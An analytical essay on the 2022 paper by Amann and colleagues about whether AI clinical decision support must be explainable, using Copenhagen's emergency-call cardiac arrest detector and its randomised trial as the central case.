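# "To explain or not to explain?" (Amann et al., 2022): when clinical decision support needs explainability

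## What was the debate about, and what had Amann and Madai argued in 2020?

*To explain or not to explain?* (2022) is a paper on whether AI software that advises medical staff must come with an explanation of its output. Julia Amann of ETH Zurich and Vince Madai of the Charité hospital in Berlin wrote it with twelve co-authors from medicine, computer science, law and philosophy. They studied one case, a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher, the medically trained person who answers, when it detects signs of a cardiac arrest. They concluded that the question is unlikely to be settled in general, and that each system needs its own assessment based on technical feasibility, how well the explanations have been validated, the setting, the users and the software's role in the decision. Two of the co-authors, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and Helle Collatz Christensen,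 initiated the Copenhagen system, so the group knew it well, but not all of its members were outsiders.

Amann and Madai had taken a firmer position a little over a year earlier. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), they and three co-authors, including Blasimme, called explainability a necessary requirement.

### The terms

A clinical decision support system is software that gives medical staff a prediction or recommendation about a patient but leaves the decision to a person. It may take the form of an alert, a reminder, a set of suggested orders or a dashboard (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022, *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*). Older systems match a patient's characteristics to stored medical knowledge. AI-based systems apply a model trained on data from earlier patients.

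Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that users cannot see how the model gets from input to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that this can be because the calculation is too complicated for any human to understand or because a company keeps it secret.

Three figures describe how well such a system performs. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition it correctly leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are real. In a hypothetical example, an emergency line receives 10,000 calls, 100 of them about a cardiac arrest. Software with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% would flag 80 of the 100, but would also raise 198 false alarms among the other 9,900 calls. Its positive predictive value would be 80 out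 of 278, or about 29%. The same thing happens with any rare condition, because a small error rate among the many people who don't have it can produce more false alarms than true ones. The dispatcher has to judge whether each alert is among the roughly 70% that are wrong, and a black box gives no explanation to help with that.

Amann and colleagues use "explainability" as a general term for information, beyond performance figures, about how a system arrives at its output. This information can be global, about the model as a whole, or local, about a single prediction. For software that estimates stroke risk, a global explanation might show that age and blood pressure carry the most weight across all patients. A local explanation might show that smoking accounts for most of a particular patient's raised risk.

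There are two technical ways to achieve explainability. One is to use an interpretable algorithm, whose decision process the intended user can follow directly, such as a small decision tree that sorts patients by pulse, breathing and temperature. The other is to apply a second algorithm, called an explanation algorithm, to a black box afterwards; LIME and SHAP are common examples. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) explains that the second algorithm usually learns from the black box's predictions instead of the original patient data, and fits a simple function that gives nearly the same outputs, often only for cases close to the one in question. For a neural network that predicts kidney failure, the result might be a short list of blood values with a weight beside each. The list is a simplified model of the network, which still makes the prediction.

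Other writers use these words differently. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 systematic review that found no agreement among 85 papers that tried to define explainability.

### Three positions

Amann and colleagues describe a debate in which some authors hold that well-validated performance is enough, while others think doctors also need explanations. A growing number say that only interpretable models can supply reliable explanations.

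The case for performance starts from how medicine already works. The philosopher Alex London, whose argument Pierce and colleagues summarise, holds that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works, because medicine knows little yet about causes, but that they can still practise responsibly. Doctors gave aspirin before they knew how it worked, and an early trial showed that citrus fruit protected sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why. Critics whom Pierce and colleagues quote reply that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. They add that people decide how an algorithm works, but not how aspirin works.

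Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the position in more detail and call it computational reliabilism. On this account, a doctor may believe an output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor can trust a dose without retracing the calculation, on the basis of comparison with known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, the record of earlier implementations, and expert judgement. They also argue against explanation algorithms. If a doctor doubts program A and is given program P to show how A works, the doctor now needs a reason to believe P, which is also opaque.

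Durán and Jongsma do not conclude that a doctor may act on an output simply because it is reliable. If a program detects a raised risk of sepsis in a preterm baby, one doctor will give antibiotics at once and another will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and the data support both choices. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this compelling but still see reasons for fear. Durán and Jongsma also leave the role of transparency unclear. They say their account does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

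Those who want explanations argue that validating a system in a trial shows how often it is right across many patients, but does not tell a doctor whether it is right about a particular one. Explanations may also expose a model that has learned something misleading. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues retell a well-known case in which a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals had more often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. But the developers wanted to estimate risk before treatment to help decide whom to admit, and the model would have advised against admitting some especially vulnerable people. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues add that the mathematics alone might not have revealed the problem, since a reader also had to know how the hospitals had treated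 the patients.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue that clinicians may be justified in preferring a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box. They defend this preference against the charge that it is a "lethal prejudice".

Rudin argues that the choice is usually unnecessary. On structured data with meaningful features, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Rudin concedes that some field may need a complete black box for high-stakes decisions, but reports never having encountered such a field. The evidence is strongest for tables of named features. For images, where deep learning has a large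 advantage, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, and a recorded emergency call is more like an image than a table.

Rudin's objection to explanation algorithms applies to any kind of data. An explanation cannot match its black box perfectly, because then it could replace the black box, so it must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when. Even when the two agree closely, they may be using different information. Rudin's example is software that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation algorithm could reproduce the predictions with a rule about race that the software never applies.

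Babic and colleagues share this distrust of explanation algorithms but would still allow black-box models. (Sara Gerke, one of the group, later co-wrote the 2022 paper.) The reasons a second algorithm gives afterwards may not be the ones behind the prediction, so a doctor who reads them gains only what the group calls "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in a medical image may produce a very different explanation. Users may also fit a plausible explanation into a story they already believe and grow overconfident. Babic and colleagues want regulators to examine how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to put more emphasis on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They make an exception for rationing, such as when software decides which patients get one of a few dialysis machines. Fairness then calls for clear rules that people know in advance, so an interpretable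 model is the better choice even if it is somewhat less accurate.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that approximate explanations, though imperfect, can improve users' working understanding of a black box, make doctor and software more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman finds the case against black boxes compelling for software that acts autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explainability.

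European policy left room for several of these views. In its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the High-Level Expert Group on AI asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust. *Explaining the black box* (2020), a paper on AI and the law, quotes the group as calling "explicability" crucial for users' trust. Amann and colleagues read the guidelines less strictly. On their reading, transparency is a key requirement, and explainability is a useful but not necessary way to achieve it. Developers who leave out explainability must provide transparency by other means, such as detailed documentation of the data and algorithms and open communication about what the system can and cannot do. The two readings are compatible if explicability is broader than explainability, but Amann and colleagues point out that the guidelines never define explicability precisely.

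### The 2020 paper

In 2020 Amann and colleagues addressed the question without focusing on a particular system. They analysed the literature from technological, legal, medical and patient perspectives, then assessed explainability against Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of biomedical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. They defined explainability as a characteristic that allows a person to reconstruct why an AI made its predictions, and they used the term for both interpretable models and explanation algorithms.

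Amann and Madai agreed with Rudin that built-in explainability is generally more accurate than an approximation, but disagreed about how much performance it sacrifices. They wrote that traditional methods such as logistic regression perform worse than neural networks for many uses, and that some approximations are still likely to be useful. Their best example is a model built by researchers at Mount Sinai hospital. It separated high-risk from other patients very well on X-ray images, but its performance collapsed when others applied it elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the machine the hospital used for its intensive care patients. An explanation method could have shown the developers this before clinical validation began. Testing at other sites also exposed the fault, so the method would mainly have saved time and money.

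The legal analysis covered informed consent, the approval of medical devices, and liability. A patient who agrees to an MRI scan need not know every detail but must learn the core principles and the risks, and Amann and colleagues argued that doctors cannot give the equivalent explanation for an opaque system. At a minimum, they wanted doctors to be able to describe the system's inputs, its outputs and how it learned from examples. Doctors could describe most of this for a black box too, so the argument from consent supports a weaker demand than the one they based on it. On approval, they found that American and European transparency requirements were vague and expected them to become more precise. They left liability to the courts. They also conceded that performance is sufficient, though only where explainability is not possible, and this concession matters for the whole paper.

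From the medical perspective, Amann and colleagues compared AI with laboratory tests. Doctors act on laboratory results and do not regard the tests as black boxes, because they know which biochemical reactions produce the results. Yet nobody can explain the result of an individual test. Amann and colleagues therefore distinguished two levels of explainability. The first level shows how a system reaches its conclusions in general, for instance by ranking its most important inputs. The second shows which features mattered for one patient's prediction. Laboratory tests have only the first level, whereas AI systems will regularly offer both. Whether doctors need the second level depends on the use and its risks.

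Doctors can manage without the second level in the laboratory, but Amann and colleagues argued that they should want it from AI because some errors remain after validation. Some of these errors are random, because medical data are noisy. Others are systematic and affect patients who differ from those in the training data. An explanation can help a doctor spot a systematic error, for example when a prediction rests on a factor that makes no clinical sense. Amann and colleagues admitted that it helps much less with random errors.

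For patients, the concern was shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. Software that shows how a patient's risk factors contribute to the result, and what different treatments might change, could support that discussion. The doctor would still need to understand the explanation and convey it accurately.

Each of the four principles led them to call for explainability. Autonomy requires that patients consent on the basis of information they can understand, and that they can see whether a system's goals match their own. Software designed to maximize survival, for example, may not suit a patient who cares more about reducing suffering. They therefore considered explainability an "ethical prerequisite" for systems that support critical medical decisions. Durán and Jongsma later attributed this worry to a lack of choice rather than to opacity. If a black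 box ranks several treatments and the doctor discusses their risks with the patient, the patient can still choose. Their reply has merit, since developers can also state what a system is designed to achieve without explaining how the model works internally.

Beneficence, the duty to seek the best outcome for the patient, requires doctors to know when to rely on a system's output and when to adapt it. When a doctor disagrees with a black box, the doctor has no good way to decide whether to trust it or their own judgment. Amann and colleagues feared that some doctors would follow the machine simply to avoid blame, and they found it hard to imagine how any black box could satisfy beneficence.

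Under non-maleficence, the duty not to harm, Amann and Madai disputed the argument that validated performance is enough. They granted that doctors still often rely on treatments because experience shows that they work, but said this did not excuse going without an explanation where one is possible. Because methods now existed that could identify at least the principal features of a model, they saw a prima facie obligation to use them, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it. Refusing, they argued, would knowingly weaken a doctor's ability to catch a misclassified patient. This argument works only if explanation algorithms are accurate enough to help doctors catch such errors, which Rudin had already disputed and Babic and colleagues would dispute again a few months later.

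On justice, Amann and colleagues cited a medical AI system that discriminated against people of colour. Explanations can help developers and doctors find such bias early by showing that a model relies on a suspect feature. Amann and colleagues again called explainability an ethical prerequisite. This is the weakest of the four arguments that it is necessary, because comparing error rates between groups can also reveal bias, without any explanation of how the model works.

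They concluded that omitting explainability threatens core ethical values in medicine and may harm individual and public health. Their concession that performance is enough where an explanation is impossible fits awkwardly with this conclusion, because it would make explainability a duty only where developers can provide it. The extent of that duty would then depend largely on whether an approximation by a second algorithm counts as providing explainability. They thought it often could, but gave no test for deciding when.

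## What happened when the cardiac arrest detector was tested in Copenhagen?

In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, the software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers, but the dispatchers did no better when they saw its alerts. This made the system an awkward case for Amann, Madai and their new co-authors to work from.

Dispatchers at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, who are nurses and paramedics, answer about 130,000 emergency calls a year from an area of 1.8 million people. Fewer than 1% of the calls concern a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood, so each dispatcher handles only 10 to 20 a year. Dispatchers recognise about three in four of these arrests during the call and can then talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions that keep blood moving. The rest go unrecognised until the ambulance arrives, and the chance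 of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute without CPR.

The project began in 2016, when the service met Corti, a new Danish company with software for finding patterns in conversations. The service had just analysed about 1,300 recorded cardiac arrest calls to learn what distinguished the ones its staff missed, according to its own slides, *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (Den Præhospitale Virksomhed, 2017). The service and Corti decided to test whether software could learn to recognise cardiac arrest calls.

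### How the system works

The system consists of two models. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes the first as a neural network that transcribes what the caller and dispatcher say. Corti had to build it because off-the-shelf products could not cope with poor sound and with callers who were shouting or distressed, and no Danish language model was readily available. The second model uses the transcript to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. According to *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), it updates this estimate every second, using everything said so far. When the probability passes a preset threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

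In an interview with Zicari and colleagues, the Copenhagen team gave an example of how an alert could arise. The dispatcher asks whether the patient is unconscious, the caller says yes, and the estimated probability of cardiac arrest goes up. If the caller then mentions blue lips, it goes up again and the alert appears. This is only an illustration, since nobody can trace a real alert back to particular words in this way.

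An early version also used background sound. Some people gasp for a while after their heart has stopped, and this "agonal breathing" is a strong sign of cardiac arrest that callers often mistake for normal breathing. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, reviewed 62 studies and found that the most often described barrier to recognition was trouble assessing breathing, especially agonal breathing. But passing buses and chairs dragged across the floor sounded like gasping and set off many false alarms, so the team restricted the system to words. It can now detect gasping only if somebody describes it.

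Amann and colleagues note that the alert shows neither which part of the conversation triggered it nor how confident the model is. In a mock-up in the 2017 slides, by contrast, a relative describes a man who has begun to gasp and make a snoring sound, and two seconds later the alert puts the probability of an attack at over 90% and suggests starting chest compressions. In the trial, fewer than one in five alerts were right, so showing such a high probability would have misled dispatchers unless the system reserved it for the clearest calls.

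Accounts agree that dispatchers remained in charge but differ on what they had to do when an alert appeared. According to Blomberg and colleagues, dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they heeded it they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. Zicari and colleagues and the 2022 paper describe an intermediate step, in which the dispatcher asked again whether the patient was conscious and breathing and then decided.

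### The test on recorded calls

Before using the system on live calls, the Copenhagen team ran it on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were cardiac arrests. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the model and 54 seconds for the dispatchers who had originally taken the calls. Often the model was only slightly faster, but in some calls it recognized the arrest minutes earlier. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 84.1% for the model and 72.5% for the dispatchers. The model's positive predictive value was lower, at 20.9% compared with 33.0% for the dispatchers.

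The comparison makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the model's input includes the dispatcher's words. When a dispatcher begins to suspect an arrest and asks the right questions, those questions make the transcript look more like an arrest call. The recordings also couldn't show whether dispatchers would act on an alert.

### The randomised trial

Blomberg and colleagues ran the trial from September 2018 to December 2019. Before it began, the lead researcher presented the system and the protocol to staff in four one-hour sessions, and every alert appeared on screen for a month so that most dispatchers would see one. The trial randomised calls rather than dispatchers. Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a program randomly showed or hid the alert.

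The service received 226,130 calls in this period, but its servers were too small, so the model processed only 169,049. It flagged 5,847 of them, and Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242. They then excluded 4,588, mostly because the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry showed no arrest, but also because, for example, the call was a repeat or CPR had already begun. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
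|---|---|---|
| Arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time from start of call to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 s | 22 s |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

None of the differences in recognition, CPR instructions or total time was statistically significant. For recognition, the trial's main outcome, the P value was .15, which means that a gap at least this large would arise about 15% of the time if alerts had no effect. (The published article contains two slips. One sentence swaps the counts for the two groups, and a table prints 93.7% for the group with alerts, although 296 of 318 is 93.1%.)

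The result is not strong evidence against the alerts, because the trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for 356 calls per group, enough for a 95% chance of detecting a gain of 10 percentage points, because the model had beaten the dispatchers by about that much on the recordings. But dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition with alerts would have been a gain of only 9.5 points. Based on the counts in the table, a 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points would require roughly 1,700 arrests in each group, which would take about seven years at this trial's pace.

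Dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of all arrests during the trial. The control group most likely did better because only arrests that the model had flagged could enter the trial. Zicari and colleagues report that people and software tended to miss the same patients, though the software missed fewer. Most calls clear enough to trigger an alert were therefore also clear enough for a dispatcher to recognise, and the comparison left out the hardest calls.

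The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so experience with the alerts may have made them more attentive on the other calls too, which would shrink any difference between the two groups of calls. The trial also did not measure survival. The Copenhagen team told Zicari and colleagues that doing so would have required running the trial in several cities or for about eight years.

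### What it would cost to obey every alert

Across all 169,049 calls, which included 1,110 confirmed arrests, the model had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%. The dispatchers had a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 99.6%.

About 657 of 100,000 such calls would involve a cardiac arrest. The model would catch 558 of these and raise false alerts on 2,583 (2.6%) of the other 99,343 calls, so about 18% of its 3,141 alerts would be correct. The dispatchers alone would recognise about 509 arrests and wrongly suspect an arrest in about 400 other calls, so more than half of their suspicions would be correct.

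Blomberg and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert, including those hidden from them. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in the group that saw alerts and 32 in the group that did not. In the group that saw alerts, they would also have recognised arrests 20 seconds earlier on average. But the service would have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, about 28 for each additional arrest recognised, which would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%.

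Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how busy the ambulances are. A missed arrest is usually fatal, and a person who does not need CPR will probably react before it does much harm. But an ambulance sent to a false alarm is unavailable to anyone else. The Copenhagen team deliberately favoured sensitivity, while trying to keep false alarms from ruining the system's credibility. Zicari and colleagues found no justification for the balance chosen.

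The detector produced 4,283 false alerts in the trial, and the service had already sent a full response to nearly two-thirds of these calls. Many of the patients presumably had something else seriously wrong with them, so not all of the false alerts were wasted.

### Why did the alerts make so little difference?

Zicari and colleagues examined this question using Z-Inspection, a procedure in which a mixed team of experts assesses an AI system against the EU expert group's ethics guidelines. About 30 people took part, including physicians, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. They called the exercise a self-assessment because Blomberg and Christensen were on the team. They did not involve Corti, to avoid a conflict of interest, and they never saw the details of the model, which are proprietary. However, they received an anonymised dataset, which they used to reproduce the trial's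 results.

The team listed ten ethical issues. One of them, E6, is that the tool is not interpretable, so a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert cannot find out why the tool raised it. Zicari and colleagues suggested that this, along with the limited training, "may have contributed" to a lack of trust. The 2022 paper grew out of this issue, though this explanation was one hypothesis among several.

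Dispatchers may have distrusted the system for reasons unrelated to explanations, for instance if they thought it was meant to expose their mistakes rather than help them learn. They may also have seen too many false alarms. The alert may have been too easy to overlook, and Zicari and colleagues wondered whether a sound would have conveyed more urgency. They also asked whether the dispatchers, who had helped to design the alert in workshops, had preferred one that put little pressure on them, though elsewhere in the same assessment they write that dispatchers had no part in designing the system. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given the staff more education.

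Zicari and colleagues also raised alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to alarms that are usually false. The trial had about 65 dispatchers and assigned 2,581 calls to a visible alert, so each dispatcher would have seen roughly 40 alerts in 16 months, or one every 12 days. That is a low rate for fatigue in the usual sense of being worn down by constant alarms. But about 33 of the 40 would have been false, enough for a dispatcher to learn that most alerts are false.

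All these hypotheses assume that dispatchers disregarded the alerts. Amann and colleagues write that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on them, and Blomberg and colleagues also thought that dispatchers had not complied. The trial data support the more modest claim that the alerts barely changed what dispatchers did, but not that dispatchers rarely acted on arrests the system had flagged. When an alert appeared on a real arrest, the dispatcher missed the arrest in only 22 of 318 calls. In the rest, dispatchers recognized the arrest on average 20 seconds after the alert. Dispatchers who saw no alert took an average of 22 seconds from when it would have appeared.

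A delay of 20 seconds does not prove that the dispatchers ignored the alert either. If the protocol was to ask again about consciousness and breathing, a dispatcher who followed it would need time to ask the questions and hear the answers. Disregarding the alert was also correct in most cases, since more than four in five alerts were false.

Neither Blomberg and colleagues nor Zicari and colleagues report asking the dispatchers why they responded as they did. Without such interviews, or a trial comparing alerts with and without explanations, we cannot tell whether the result came from missing explanations, false alarms, poor training or a lack of room for improvement. The lack of room for improvement explains much of the result even if the dispatchers did not distrust the alerts.

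The assessment did find that the system missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish, had a heavy dialect, or were not beside the patient, a weakness that the averages don't show. Dispatchers can often switch to English or German, but the speech model processed every call as if it were in Danish.

### What became of the system

The service put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, before the trial results appeared in January 2021. The system had no CE mark, the label showing that a medical device meets European requirements, although Zicari and colleagues thought it was very likely a medical device. The regional government's catalogue of AI projects, *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (Region Hovedstaden, 2021), lists it as permanent decision support under a headline saying that AI saves more lives. In the entry, Freddy Lippert, the service's director and a co-author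 of the trial, says the system makes it possible to recognise 10% more arrests. The entry mentions published results but omits that dispatchers who saw the alerts did not recognise a significantly greater share of arrests.

Lippert also announced work on strokes, heart attacks and COVID-19. In an undated account, Corti describes the use of its software for COVID-19 calls. In 2023, members of the Copenhagen service and Corti published *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn et al.), which again used past calls. In February 2022, Amann and colleagues still described the cardiac arrest system as in use, but it is unclear whether Copenhagen uses it today.

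Corti also tried its software in France and Italy in 2018 and 2019. *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, written by staff of Corti and the European Emergency Number Association, reports that the software detected 3.9 percentage points more arrests than Italian call-takers, and that fewer arrests were missed in the French pilot too. Both sets of figures come from historical calls. In the French test, 117 of 232 calls were arrests, a far higher share than any emergency line receives, so the results are of little use for estimating how many false alarms a dispatcher would face.

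Other emergency services have used such software without a published trial of their own. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical emergency calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026), an article on EMS1, a news site for ambulance staff. A 2019 memo had warned that such software could be biased by accent, disability or race, and EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that experts now want the department to suspend the software until a public evaluation is complete.

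The Copenhagen trial appears to be the only randomised test of AI alerts for dispatchers. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues, who searched the literature up to June 2024, found no other randomised trial of any method for improving dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest. Silva, Pretto and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, searched to June 2025 and found only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response, two of them from the Copenhagen group. Puticiu and colleagues, who searched to October 2025, add an observational study of 851 arrests in which the software was on average 28 seconds faster than dispatchers. They also write that the Copenhagen trial "further validated" real-time support, but they don't mention that the difference between the 93.1% and 90.5% they quote was not significant. None of these reviews could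 include a trial published after October 2025.

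## Why does the paper say that the need for explanation depends on the case?

Amann and colleagues reached this conclusion by imagining two futures for the Copenhagen system, one as a black box and one with explanations, and working out what each would require. The requirements depended on details that differ in other systems, such as how many seconds a dispatcher has, who reads the explanation and whether anyone has checked that it is accurate.

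The paper draws on four online workshops from the Z-Inspection assessment, with 23, 29, 23 and 8 participants. The initiators of the Copenhagen system took part, along with researchers and practitioners from medicine, computer science and the social sciences. Nobody built or tested any explanations, so the second scenario is based on what the group expected dispatchers to do with them. Neither scenario uses an interpretable algorithm, the option Rudin prefers.

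Amann and colleagues take each scenario through three layers: technical considerations, human factors, and the role the system plays in the decision.

### The system as a black box

On the technical side, if nobody can explain an alert, only excellent performance in high-quality randomised trials can justify using the system widely. That performance must hold for every kind of caller, time of day and telephone line. In Denmark, it must hold for every dialect and accent, including those of minorities. This matters more for a black box because dispatchers cannot spot a wrong prediction, and neural networks can assign high confidence to their errors. If developers cannot find enough recordings from some group, Amann and colleagues want the software at least to detect speech it recognises poorly, notify the dispatcher and withhold its prediction.

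Human factors make validation difficult because the dispatchers who need convincing that the system works also operate it in the trial. If they don't trust it, they ignore its alerts, so the trial finds no benefit and produces no evidence that could win their trust. Amann and colleagues think this happened in Copenhagen. They propose a teaching module for dispatchers that covers how the system works, what its performance figures mean in practice and what to do when an alert appears. Dispatchers should see the module while the researchers are still designing the trial, so that their criticism can change it.

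The problem is real, but it is limited to testing whether alerts help dispatchers, which depends on dispatchers acting on them. Measuring the model's accuracy doesn't require anyone to trust it. Blomberg and colleagues measured accuracy on all the calls the model processed, including those where the dispatcher saw no alert. A trial of the alerts would need dispatchers to follow a protocol, but not to believe in the system, much as patients in a drug trial take a pill without knowing whether it works. Explanations would not remove the problem, since dispatchers would have to rely on them before any trial had shown that they help.

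The dispatcher sees either an alert or no alert, and every alert looks equally certain. Amann and colleagues argue that dispatchers who cannot tell a good alert from a bad one can benefit from the system only by deferring to it. Leaving out explanations therefore changes the system's role from supporting decisions to driving them. Dispatchers give up much of their autonomy but remain responsible for the outcome.

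### The system with explanations

The explanation algorithm LIME could highlight the words that most influenced an alert. It removes words from the transcript, reruns the model on each altered version and estimates how much each word contributed to the result. LIME works without access to the model's internals, but it requires running the model many times, and the model belongs to Corti. With Corti's cooperation, developers could use more specialised methods or train the network to produce justifications along with its predictions.

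Developers would then have to check that the highlighted words influenced the alert and that dispatchers can use them. Amann and colleagues admit that experts disagree about which explanation methods are best, and that no measurement can identify the most useful type of explanation in advance.

On human factors, Amann et al. want dispatchers to be trained in the display's limits and to help design it, because they would have to take it in during a call. They also expect dispatchers to find the explanations easy to judge, because they think dispatchers and the network reach decisions by a similar process. This is doubtful, because a dispatcher pictures a patient and asks what could make someone look and breathe like that, while the network responds to patterns of words that accompanied cardiac arrests in earlier calls. A highlighted word may therefore influence the dispatcher and the network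 for different reasons.

If all this worked, the system would give dispatchers a second opinion and the reasons for it. Dispatchers could benefit from its higher sensitivity and use their own expertise to filter out the false alarms.

### Two imagined calls

A woman calls because her husband has collapsed in the kitchen. The dispatcher asks whether he is breathing, and she says yes, he snores every now and then. As the dispatcher moves on to the address, an alert appears with "snores" and "every now and then" highlighted, and he realises that this could be agonal breathing. He asks her to say "now" each time her husband takes a breath, hears nothing for ten seconds and starts CPR instructions. An alert without highlights would have prompted him to ask again whether the man was breathing, and she would probably have said yes again.

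In another call, a man shouts over a bad line that his father has fainted at dinner. The dispatcher suspects a cardiac arrest and asks whether the father is unconscious, whether he is breathing normally and whether his lips are blue. The son says he doesn't know. An alert appears with "unconscious", "breathing" and "blue" highlighted. All three words come from the dispatcher's own questions, which can trigger the model, as Zicari and colleagues warned. Because the highlights look like independent confirmation of three classic signs, they make the error more convincing, and the dispatcher tells the son to start compressions on a man who is already regaining consciousness.

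A display that marked who said what would prevent this mistake, but false alerts will often still come with sensible-looking phrases, because the model raises an alert when a conversation resembles an arrest call. About 18% of the alerts in the trial were right. Suppose convincing phrases accompany 90% of the true alerts. If they also accompany 60% of the false ones, seeing them raises the chance that an alert is right only to about 25%. If they accompany 10% of the false ones, the chance rises to about 66%. The value of highlighting depends on the real rates, which are unknown.

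Highlights also appear only with alerts, so when the system misses a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher has nothing to examine. Amann and colleagues complain that a black box offers no safeguard against either false positives or false negatives, but highlighted phrases would help only with false positives.

### Does a black box support a decision at all?

Amann and colleagues draw a more general claim from the case, which they think the literature has neglected. The argument runs as follows:

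1. A system supports a decision only if the person can use its output to make an informed decision.
2. When a dispatcher disagrees with a black box, the dispatcher has no information about which of them is right. Amann and colleagues call this an "epistemic gap".
3. The dispatcher can then only comply or not comply, and neither is an informed decision.
4. Validated explanations would close the gap, because the dispatcher could judge how reliable each alert is.
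5. Therefore, whether the system has such explanations determines whether it is a decision support system.

The paper describes the black-box system using three classes from Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), which advised the federal government on data and algorithms. In an algorithm-based decision, a person relies wholly or partly on information from an algorithm. In an algorithm-driven decision, a person still decides, but the algorithm's output restricts their ability to do so in practice. An algorithm-determined decision takes effect automatically, with no human decision in the individual case. Amann and colleagues class the black-box system as closest to algorithm-driven and the version with validated explanations as algorithm-based. They add that patients might do better if dispatchers had no part in the decision, though the model would still need a dispatcher to ask the questions.

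The Commission's definitions do not fit this use well. Its definition of an algorithm-based decision does not require an explanation, and its definition of an algorithm-driven decision depends on how much freedom the person actually has. Copenhagen's dispatchers were free to dismiss alerts, and they handled calls in much the same way with and without them. Their decisions would be algorithm-driven if the service made them obey the alerts. Zicari and colleagues discussed that possibility and saw a conflict between saving more lives and leaving dispatchers in control. But adding highlighted phrases to an alert would not give dispatchers more freedom if they had to obey it. The employer's rules therefore affect the system's role at least as much as explanations do.

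The second premise is also too strong. Dispatchers can know the system's track record. In the trial, about 18% of calls with an alert concerned a cardiac arrest, compared with fewer than 1% of all calls, so an alert is substantial evidence even without a reason. A dispatcher can combine it with what the caller has said and ask another question. Smoke alarms and the laboratory tests that Amann and Madai discussed in 2020 also support decisions without giving reasons.

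A weaker version of the argument still holds. An unexplained alert is a good reason to check, but it helps much less once the dispatcher has checked and still disagrees. The dispatcher then has a real gap in knowledge, which a reason for the alert could help to close.

### Showing a probability

The screen could also give the dispatcher more information without an explanation by showing the probability that the model already computes, as the service's 2017 mock-up did. Amann and colleagues mention "other confidence estimates" as a possible safeguard but do not develop the idea into a scenario.

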